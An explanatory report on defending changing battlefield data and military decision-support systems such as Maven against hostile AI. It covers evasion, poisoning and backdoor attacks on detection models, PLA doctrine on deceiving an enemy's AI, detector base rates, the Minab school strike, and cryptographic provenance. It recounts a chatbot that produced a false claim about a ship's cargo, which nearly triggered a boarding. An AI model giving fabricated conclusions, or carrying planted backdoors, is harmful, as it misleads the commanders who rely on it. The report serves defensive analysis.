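# Protecting changing battlefield data from hostile AI, and imposing costs on adversaries who use AI against military forces

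## What battlefield data is, and how it can be attacked

Battlefield data is information that armed forces collect in or about a combat area. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) includes in this category terrain and weather, the positions and movements of fighters, data on civilians, electronic warfare, logistics and the performance of equipment. The volume of data has grown sharply as sensors have become smaller and more common, and software now sorts much of it before anyone sees it. A decision-support system is software that combines many such sources and suggests assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

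A force that relies on such software gives its enemy a reason to attack the data. The enemy can steal the data, falsify it or cut off access to it, and can also use its own AI to find the forces the data describes. This raises the questions of how far a military can protect data that changes by the minute, and whether it can stop either kind of attack from being worthwhile.

Battlefield data is poor to begin with. Finance and social media companies work with fairly orderly records, but Kot and colleagues point out that battlefields seldom yield complete and consistent ones, because conditions are harsh and changing, and there is an opponent. For instance, a drone's flight log records the breaks that enemy jamming caused in its radio link. Developers prize such logs because they can use them to build drones that cope better with jamming.

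### From a drone's camera to a commander's screen

Suppose a drone films a truck on a road. The example is invented, but the steps below follow public accounts of Maven, mainly *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how one US Army corps developed the system.

The camera turns the scene into video frames, and the drone radios them to a ground station with a time and position attached. A computer-vision model, a program that labels objects in images, then processes the frames. Its developers trained it by running a learning algorithm over many images that people had already labelled. The algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly matched the human ones. Applying the trained model to new images is called inference. Here, it produces a label and a yellow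 box around the truck on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the result.

A single detection is weak evidence, so the system also performs fusion, which combines the detection with information from other sources about the same object or place, such as a radar return, an intercepted transmission, a satellite picture or a written report. Everything appears on one map. An officer can then ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, about the truck. The model can draw on its training, and software can also look up relevant documents, a step called retrieval, and pass them to the model with the question.

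If the officer selects the truck as a target, the system lists the aircraft or guns that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, sensor feeds show the result and the system stores a damage assessment, which is also battlefield data. If the truck was a decoy and nobody noticed, the assessment wrongly records that a real truck was destroyed.

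### Where an enemy can interfere

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attacker can break. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means the data, and the computers that process it, can be used when needed. The table shows where an enemy could steal, alter or block the report of the truck.

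| Stage | Steal | Alter | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and camera | Capture the drone and its stored footage | Disguise the truck, or put a decoy in its place | Hide the road with smoke, or shoot the drone down |
| Radio link | Intercept the video | Insert false images or positions | Jam the signal |
| Detection model | Copy the model's behaviour by querying it | Corrupt its training images, or shape what the camera records | Swamp it with clutter |
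| Fusion | Read the combined picture | Plant a false report in the weakest source | Cut off a source |
| Retrieval | Draw out files through the language model | Plant a misleading document | Delete files, or bury them in junk |
| Screen and approval | Use a stolen account | Change a label, a coordinate or a priority | Disable the network or data centre behind the screen |
| Damage assessment | Learn which strikes the other side counts as successes | Fake wreckage, or conceal real damage | Keep drones away from the site |

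Data integrity means that data has not been altered, not that it is true. A video of an inflatable tank can reach a commander unaltered and still mislead them. Data can also become false without enemy action, by going out of date. This may have happened on the first day of the Iran war, when a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI; the Pentagon has not released its own findings.

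Researchers call the main attacks on the models themselves evasion, poisoning and model extraction. Evasion means changing what a trained model is shown so that it gives a wrong output, as when netting breaks up the truck's outline. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up, so that later outputs are wrong. Model extraction means querying a model repeatedly to copy it or to draw out sensitive information. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence department site, lists sensors, communication links and the places where people store and label data as the points of entry. Poisoning a training set requires access to the data well before the battle, while evasion may only require the truck's owner to cover it with a net.

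Fusing data from several sources can make a system more or less vulnerable to attack. Arif recommends using independent types of sensor, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. A decoy that fools a camera, for example, may well fail against radar. But fusion can also bring in weaker sources. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* (2026), an article by Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco that first appeared in Lawfare, explains that militaries mix their own intelligence with commercial and open-source material because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. The article mentions a Chinese merchant ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI system using such a mixture misled analysts about its cargo.

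The people on the path are weak points too. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer to them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. An analyst who confirms boxes all day under such pressure is a weaker safeguard than the term "human validation" implies.

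Writers use the term "adversarial AI" in two senses. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) uses it for attacks on AI, meaning actions that disrupt, deny or manipulate an AI system. Other writers use it for attacks that use AI, such as Iran's reported use of commercial models to find American bases. The distinction matters for defence because protecting a military's own data does not stop an enemy's model from analysing satellite pictures of its airfields. "Counter-AI" is a clearer name for the first sense. It means any action meant to make an opponent's AI fail by attacking its data, its model, or its computers and links.

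### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project led to a software platform called the Maven Smart System. Much of its development took place in exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in those exercises matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Soldiers in the exercises also noticed a detection algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. The weather had changed the data the algorithm received, a problem known as drift, which can happen without enemy action.

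In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs that Maven combined during the war. These inputs kept changing during the fighting. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Adding data this quickly is a strength, as he presented it, but it leaves little time to check new sources, and the statement does not describe how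 anyone checked them.

Maven restricts what each user can open according to role and clearance, which limits the damage from one stolen account. But it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a count that *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) attributes to the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley told Congress that everyone from forward operators to the president shares its picture, so an error that once would have stayed in one system can now reach all of them. The number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

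Officials credit Maven with a large part in the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, and Stanley testified that the system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post account in which unnamed sources said that Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had together proposed hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans make the final decision on what to shoot.

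These figures deserve some caution because they come mostly from officials arguing for more money and wider adoption. They count targets struck, but do not include the share of detections that were correct or the share of aim points that were decoys. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment in the spring when asked how Maven had performed in the war. So there is good evidence that the system was fast and widely used, but very little on how well it works against an opponent who tries to deceive it.

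Stanley's testimony described only one Iranian countermeasure, physical attacks with drones and missiles on commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites a Guardian report that this was perhaps the first documented case of a state deliberately targeting such centres to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence capabilities. The centres mainly served civilian customers such as banks and hospitals, and Stanley reported no effect on Maven.

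### What Chinese military writers propose

Chinese military thought already included strikes on data centres. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) treat an enemy's AI as a set of targets, and their articles show defenders what attacks to expect. A February article in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily (2020), named data, computing power and algorithms as the advantages to build for future war, and argued that the first contest would be over control of data. A second PLA Daily article that May called breaking into a potential enemy's systems normal in war and warned that algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data.

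A later PLA Daily series turned those foundations into a target list. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises its argument, which is that the surest way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack all three at once:

- **Data.** Troops feed the enemy junk or corrupted examples and change how their own equipment registers on sensors. Coatings and emitters can give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of a different one, down to the vibration of its engine.
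- **Algorithms.** Crafted inputs exploit a model's weak spots, so that it misidentifies objects or spends its time on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power.** "Hard-kill" attacks use weapons or cyber operations against data centres and links. "Soft-kill" attacks fill the area with electromagnetic noise, which ties up scarce processors and slows decisions.

A 2024 study by PLA researchers also describes backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the truck example, the model would label trucks correctly in every test but fail on one that carried a particular mark.

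Defense One also describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which the Red commander scattered decoy guns and simulated troop signatures across the range. The Blue force, which had AI assistance with targeting, fired on the decoys and revealed its own positions. It had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. The exercise shows that the PLA practises deception against AI-assisted targeting. It is much weaker evidence of how the same decoys would perform against American sensors, because both sides were Chinese and the account of the ruse comes from the winning commander.

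The rest of the evidence calls for the same caution. Chinese firms advertise multispectral camouflage and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, but advertisements don't show how well these products work. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA procurement requests, found many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American space systems. These show what the PLA wants, and perhaps what it lacks. All of this doctrine, commentary, training and marketing provides no evidence that China has fielded a system able to corrupt or blind something like Maven.

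Similar ideas appear outside China. Defense News' *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, urges Washington to pollute the data behind Chinese language models and compares this to the foil strips the Allies used to blind German radar. 張, in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article on Chinese wargaming in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends data pollution and tactical deception against the PLA's decision systems. PLA writers also worry about the weaknesses of their own systems, and want commanders to train in spotting and overruling bad machine advice. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* uses the same division into data, algorithms and computing power. It judges that military AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, but that the consequences change once commanders cannot see or decide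 without the system. That seems right, and it is a reason to take the Chinese writings seriously as a planning guide, even though they do not prove what China can do.

### Denial, cost imposition and punishment

A defender can try to stop each attack as it comes, or try to persuade the adversary not to attack. Strategists distinguish several ways to persuade an adversary.

Denial deters an attacker by making the attack unlikely to succeed. A thief who sees a heavy steel lock on a bicycle expects to fail and walks on. Cost imposition makes an adversary spend more time or money, or accept more risk, for the same result. A ticket website that sets every buyer a puzzle makes each seat slower and more expensive for a tout to get, though the tout can still buy two hundred. Punishment threatens harm in return. A shop that promises to prosecute thieves relies on that threat, and its goods may be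 as easy to pocket as anywhere else.

Protecting data works even if the attacker is never identified, but a credible threat of punishment requires knowing who attacked, which is often hard when the attack corrupts a data feed. Cost imposition can succeed without preventing any attacks, but only if the defender spends less than it makes the adversary spend. Stanley told Congress that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone was "a losing equation". An inflatable decoy radar vehicle that draws such a missile puts the larger expense on the enemy, provided that the enemy's sensors and models identify it as real.

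## Why changing data is harder to protect than stored data

To stop an enemy from falsifying data, a defender must first be able to detect false data, which is much easier when the data is supposed to stay the same. Suppose an army keeps an archive of last year's drone footage. When an archivist stores a file, a program can compute its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the entire file. Changing even one pixel produces a different string. If the archivist keeps the hashes where an intruder can't reach them, anyone can later recompute them and check in seconds whether a file has changed. An audit log records who opened the archive and when, and a backup lets the archivist restore the original.

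All of this depends on having a reference copy, a version everyone agrees is correct. Live battlefield data keeps changing, so there is no fixed copy to compare it with. It also soon stops being useful, and the true answer becomes known late or never.

A truck driving at 40 km/h covers about 6.7 kilometres in ten minutes. If its last reported position is ten minutes old and it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. If the latest report may be false, restoring a backup does not help, because the position in the backup is out of date.

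Each new reading should also differ from the last, so a difference isn't evidence of tampering in the way a mismatched hash is. Analysts can learn what normal traffic on a road looks like, but the pattern changes when a bridge falls or the enemy starts moving at night. The "normal" data also already contains a lot of deception. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, because the enemy still camouflages them. A baseline recorded on that front would therefore include a lot of successful concealment.

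To find out whether a reported truck really was one, someone has to inspect the wreck or capture the ground. Most reports are never checked this way. Those that are checked are mainly ones that someone acted on, so a force learns something about the targets it struck but almost nothing about the reports it dismissed. This makes it hard to measure in the field how accurate a model is or how often an enemy has fooled it.

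Hashing a video frame as the camera records it is still worthwhile, because the receiver can tell whether anyone altered the frame on the way. But the hash can't show whether a truck in the frame was real or is still there.

### The school in Minab

Data that nobody has tampered with can become dangerous as it goes out of date. The best-documented recent case is the strike on the school in Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report on the preliminary findings of the US military's investigation, which were that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, says Pentagon officials intend to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest.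 The details below therefore come mostly from unnamed officials, but they spoke to several news organisations and their accounts agree on the main points.

In 2013, the school and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard stood in the same compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

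An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note never reached the commanders because the analyst had entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated its entry.

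A hash check on this entry would have passed. No one has reported any tampering, and the coordinates pointed to a real place. Only the label was out of date. An unchanged file is a good sign in an archive, but this entry became more misleading the longer it went without an update.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts about old records that needed re-verification, and that commanders set them aside to move faster. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had refreshed mobile and high-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for tracking where targets are, because missile launchers move and buildings don't, but it works badly for tracking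 what a building is used for.

AI's role is less clear. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though NDTV notes that nobody could say why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It has since reportedly changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Military Times, citing Semafor, reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, because people had curated the stale data. These accounts are compatible, because the false label came from a neglected database and the staff's trust in Maven removed one of the remaining chances to catch it. Staff cuts removed another, since Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one and no such specialist reviewed the site.

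According to a New York Times report that NDTV cites, the satellite pictures used for the targeting were seven years old and did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown it, since commercial pictures from 2018 did. Perhaps the military's pictures were older or poorer than reported, or perhaps nobody examined them for signs of civilian use. If nobody examined them, newer pictures alone would not have prevented the strike.

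Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This would quite likely have caught the school. But an enemy can edit public information too, and if a force automatically removed every "school" from its target list, its enemy would have a reason to relabel barracks as schools. The comparison is useful for prompting a review, but a person still has to carry it out.

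### Drift, error and manipulation

In Minab, the data did not reflect changes on the ground. The opposite problem occurs when the data changes and someone has to work out why.

Imagine that a detection model usually counts 30 trucks a day on a certain road, and one day it counts 12. This could be drift, as with the algorithm that got worse when the weather shifted during the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. Rain has lowered the contrast in the video, and the model is missing trucks. It could be an honest error, such as a technician entering the wrong grid square, so that the drone films a side road. Or the enemy could have covered 18 trucks with netting. (There may also simply be fewer trucks, which is drift of a harmless sort, as the model is then working correctly.)

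The count is 12 in every case. To tell the causes apart, an officer needs evidence from outside the count:

| Cause | What happened | What would reveal it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rain made the trucks harder to see | Counts fall on other rainy roads too, and recover when the sky clears | Adjust or retrain the model |
| Honest error | The drone is filming a side road | The terrain in the video doesn't match the map | Correct the setting |
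| Manipulation | The enemy netted 18 trucks | The count stays low in clear weather, while radar still shows 30 vehicles | Rely on other sensors and look for more concealment |

Bayes' rule shows why studying the count doesn't help. The odds between two explanations after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the officer initially considers rain nine times as likely as netting. If both would produce a count of 12 equally often, the ratio is 1, and rain remains nine times as likely. If the sky then clears and the count stays low, and this is 20 times as probable with netting as with rain, the odds become 20 to 9 in favour of netting. The officer can therefore find out eventually, but only after the rain has stopped, and by then the trucks may have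 reached their destination.

A clever enemy will make this harder by timing the manipulation to match a real change in conditions. If the drivers put up their nets just as the rain begins, the manipulation looks like drift for as long as the rain lasts. The model's ordinary mistakes also hide manipulation. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven correctly identifies roughly 60% of objects. When a model is wrong that often without enemy interference, analysts have little reason to find another wrong label suspicious.

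Getting the cause wrong can do more damage than the original change. If developers assume drift and retrain the model on the new images, they may teach it that netted trucks are bushes. If commanders mistake a malfunction for an attack, they may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

One response is to design automated systems that act quickly when confidence is warranted, and slow down and recalibrate when conditions shift. *Resiliency*, a page from IoBT, a research alliance on networked battlefield sensors, describes this goal but reports no field results. But an enemy able to trigger the slowdown at will could use it to gain time, perhaps just by filling a road with odd-looking but harmless traffic.

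### What it costs to check the alarms

Suppose a force buys software that flags 99% of manipulated reports but also flags 1% of honest ones. The force receives 10,000 reports a day, and the enemy has manipulated 10 of them.

Each day, the software flags an average of 9.9 of the 10 manipulated reports and 99.9 of the 9,990 honest ones, or 1%. That makes about 110 alarms, of which about 10, or 9%, are real. Most alarms are false, even though the software makes few errors on either kind of report, because honest reports are so much more common. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate here is the share of all reports that are manipulated.

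If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the force needs 55 hours of analysts' time a day, about 50 of them for reports that have nothing wrong with them. Seven analysts working eight-hour shifts would be just enough if they did nothing else and the alarms arrived at convenient times. But alarms arrive day and night, every 13 minutes on average, and battles tend to produce many reports at once.

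The delay caused by checking a report matters more than the analyst's wages. If a report on a moving truck is useful for ten minutes and a check takes thirty, the report expires before the analyst clears it. The enemy therefore benefits from every false alarm, even though it did not tamper with the report.

The force could discard everything the software flags. This would remove 99% of the manipulation and only 1% of the honest reports, a loss that seems acceptable if ten other reports cover the same road. But such software generally flags reports because they are unusual, and an unusual report may be the one that matters most, such as the first sighting of a column where nobody expected one.

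The share of alarms that are real also depends on things the defender doesn't control or know. The table varies the example but keeps 10,000 reports a day, a detector that catches 99% of manipulated reports, and half an hour per check.

| Situation | Manipulated reports | Honest reports wrongly flagged | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1% | 110 | 9% | 55 |
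| Quiet day | 1 | 1% | 101 | 1% | 50 |
| Heavy attack | 500 | 1% | 590 | 84% | 295 |
| Change in the weather | 10 | 5% | 509 | 2% | 255 |
| Better detector | 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 10 |

On a quiet day, analysts check about a hundred alarms to find one manipulated report. After weeks of this they will probably start to dismiss alarms carelessly, and a patient enemy could wait for that. The weather row combines the base-rate problem with drift. Developers tune a detector on past honest reports, so it flags more honest reports when they start to look different. The workload nearly quintuples even though the enemy has done nothing new.

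Developers can improve the detector most by reducing false alarms. Catching all 10 manipulated reports instead of 9.9 would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half. A second check can also help. If an independent sensor re-examined the 110 flagged reports with the same error rates, about 11 alarms would remain, and about 90% of them would be real. But independence is hard to achieve. If the same fog degrades the camera and the second sensor, both will flag the same genuine reports, so the second check will add delay and remove few false alarms.

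These calculations assume the error rates are known. In practice, developers estimate them from tests in which they know which reports they manipulated. A force at war seldom finds out which of its unflagged reports were false, so it can't easily tell whether its detector still catches 99% of false reports, or whether it ever did against this enemy.

### The Chinese ship

People, rather than a detector, stopped the operation against the Chinese ship in spring 2026. CNN's report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four unnamed sources. Many outlets have since repeated the story, but they all draw on CNN and so don't independently confirm it.

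The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence from government databases, and that CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial or government product. The chatbot's answer was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

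The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders treated it as sound and prepared to intercept the ship. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the intercept. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

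Nobody has reported an attacker, and the published facts are consistent with an accidental error. They don't suggest drift, such as a change in the kind of manifests the chatbot received. The type of error is less clear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the chatbot could also have misidentified the cargo by misreading a real entry in the manifest. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, so the public doesn't know the correct answer.

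An enemy could have produced the same false report on purpose, for example by planting a misleading document among the open sources. The report would have looked the same to the commanders, who could not have told from reading it whether it was a mistake or a deception. To find out, someone would need the analyst's query, the documents the chatbot drew on and the original intelligence about the manifest. Hashes of those documents would not have exposed an honest error, since every document may have been authentic and unaltered, with the falsehood first appearing in the chatbot's answer.

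The second use of AI made things worse by hiding where the claim came from. Military readers are used to trusting the standard format, which normally implies that an analyst has weighed the sources. If the commanders had received the chatbot's raw answer, they might have asked about the evidence sooner. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

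Officials caught the error in favourable circumstances. The claim was extraordinary, it concerned one ship, and acting on it risked a clash with China, so senior people had a reason to go back to the sources. By contrast, the school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and its database entry looked ordinary.

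## Access control, encryption and proof of origin

The commanders who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship could not see where the claim about its cargo had come from. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, would have let them trace the claim to the chatbot. Armies can build such records with the cryptographic tools that protect online banking, and add rules about who may open which data. These tools are good at keeping outsiders away from data, but they do much less against false data that arrives through a legitimate channel, and several of them stop working properly when radios fail.

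### Encrypting, signing and checking a report

Suppose the drone that filmed the truck sends a short report: one truck, a grid reference, 14:32. Before the flight, a technician loads two keys, which are very large numbers, onto the drone. The drone shares one key with its ground station and uses it to encrypt traffic. The other is a private key that never leaves the drone. It has a matching public key, which anyone may know and which lets others check the drone's signatures. The report then goes through these steps:

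1. The drone adds its identity, the time and a serial number to the report and computes a hash of the whole.
2. It uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches that to the report.
3. It encrypts the report and signature with the shared key and transmits them.
4. The ground station decrypts them with the same key.
5. The station looks up the drone's certificate, a file in which a trusted office vouches that this public key belongs to this drone until a certain date. It also checks that the office has not revoked the certificate.
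6. The station computes the hash of the report it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
7. It rejects the report if the time is too old or the serial number has appeared before.

The usual encryption standard is AES-256, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued by the US National Security Agency with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. An AES-256 key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for an enemy to try. But encryption hides only the content of a message, so the enemy can still detect that a drone is transmitting, locate it, and jam it.

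A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method, shows how steps 2 and 6 fit together. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 5, the drone computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The station computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the grid reference on the way, the hash would be a different number and the check would fail. To sign a false report, an enemy needs the private key, 7, which they can find by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no existing computer can split. A large enough quantum computer could, so the guidance recommends newer signature methods that resist quantum computers.

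Step 7 matters because a signature does not expire. If an enemy records the drone's report and sends it again an hour later, the signature will still be valid.

### Authentic but false

A valid signature proves that someone with the drone's private key signed the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report could still be false.

An enemy can make a supply vehicle report a false position by imitating the signals of navigation satellites. The vehicle's receiver picks up signals from several satellites, each of which gives the satellite's location and the time of sending. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the receiver can calculate its distance from each satellite and find the one position that fits all of them. If the enemy transmits imitation signals, timed as they would arrive at a crossroads 3 km to the east, and the receiver follows those instead,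 it will place the vehicle at the crossroads even though the receiver is genuine and its arithmetic is correct. The vehicle's computer then signs the false position and sends it.

Headquarters finds a valid certificate, a matching signature, a new serial number and a recent time, but the vehicle is 3 km from where the map puts it. The position was already false when the vehicle signed it, so no later check on the signature can reveal the error. If the staff treat a valid signature as confirmation, they may trust the false position more than an unsigned one. A drone that followed the same false signals would also misplace everything it filmed, because it calculates the position of what it films from its own.

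| What happened | Do the checks stop it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy without a key invents a report | Yes | |
| An enemy changes the grid reference on the way | Yes | |
| An enemy resends an hour-old report | Yes, if the station checks the time and serial number | |
| An enemy captures a tablet and sends reports from it | Only once someone has revoked its key | Its owner reports the loss, or the tablet behaves oddly |
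| False satellite signals mislead a receiver | No | A wheel counter, a landmark or another sensor |
| A soldier types the wrong grid square | No | A map, or a second observer |

Engineers can move authentication closer to the source of the data. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that an enemy can't easily imitate, though an enemy may still rebroadcast genuine ones with a delay. Headquarters can also check whether a reported position is plausible. A lorry whose reported position jumps 3 km in ten seconds would have to be travelling at 1,080 km/h. A false position that drifts gradually from the true one would pass this check, and detecting it takes independent sensors, which have their own weaknesses.

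The same limit applies to pictures. The allied guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed records attached to a media file that show who made it and how it was edited, but it acknowledges that they can't show whether the content is true. Unsigned data can still be true. A villager's phone call about tanks on the road has no signature, but a force that ignored it for that reason would lose a useful warning.

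### Access labels and zero trust

Signatures protect the truck report from alteration, but headquarters also has to decide who may read it. It can attach a label to the report, such as "Secret; may go to Britain and Australia; targeting staff only". When someone asks for the report, software compares the label with that person's clearance, nationality and job. An American or British targeting officer with the right clearance gets it, but a French targeting officer or an American mechanic with the same clearance doesn't. Headquarters has to sign the label together with the report, because otherwise a thief could edit the label.

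Labels get harder to apply when a system fuses data. The allied guidance recommends that an AI system's output generally carry the same classification as its input. Suppose the truck's symbol on the map combines Secret video with a Top Secret intercept. The symbol becomes Top Secret, and a platoon leader about to drive down that road can't see it. Someone can write a less detailed version for the platoon, but that takes time, and if it leaves out the intercept, the platoon leader also loses part of the truck's provenance. With a language model, the software has to check a document's label before retrieving it, because once the model has the document, its contents may appear in an answer.

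Labels are of little use if an intruder can go around the software that enforces them. Older networks check people at the boundary and largely trust whoever is inside. "Zero trust" is a way of designing a network on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. For every request, the network checks who is asking, from which device, whether that device's software is in order, and whether the label allows it. It then opens only the requested item, for a short time, and logs the decision. (The name exaggerates, since everyone still has to trust the office that issues certificates and the software that makes the decisions.)

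### When a unit loses contact

All these checks rely on current information about keys, people and devices, which usually comes from a headquarters or data centre. The U.S. Army's *Sensing & Counter-Sensing* (2025), a leaflet on future battlefields, lists "denied, degraded, intermittent and limited communications" among the conditions the Army expects.

In a hypothetical case, a company loses contact with headquarters at 08:00 and regains it at 14:00. Soon after 08:00, the enemy captures one of its tablets, still logged in. Headquarters learns of this from another unit and revokes the tablet's certificate, but the company's other devices don't receive the revocation for hours. Until then, they accept the tablet's reports as authentic. The tablet also holds the shared encryption key, so the enemy can read the company's radio traffic until everyone changes keys.

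One remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. Suppose every device renewed its credentials just before an outage that lasts from 08:00 to 14:00. If credentials last one hour, the captured tablet stops working by 09:00, but so do all the others, and the soldiers are locked out for five hours. If they last three hours, the enemy has access for up to three hours and the soldiers are locked out for three. If they last all day, the soldiers keep their access throughout, but the enemy has nearly six hours. Shortening the lifetime therefore reduces the enemy's access only by locking the soldiers out for longer.

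The company commander could have the power to revoke keys locally. That would considerably shorten the period of danger if the commander noticed the loss, but an enemy who captured the commander's own tablet could then lock out the whole company.

Permissions also go out of date. An officer whom headquarters dismissed at 10:00 can still open files at noon, while a medic who joined the company that morning can't see where the casualties are. Logs, meanwhile, reach headquarters late. If the captor copies the company's map at 09:30, a nearby device may record it, but headquarters can't react before 14:00. Expiry dates can fail too, because many devices set their clocks by satellite navigation, and a false signal that turns a clock back can make an expired certificate look valid.

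### The Army's memo on its own prototype

In September 2025, an internal review found that Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system the US Army was about to test, lacked basic access controls. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, describes the 5 September memo by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype.

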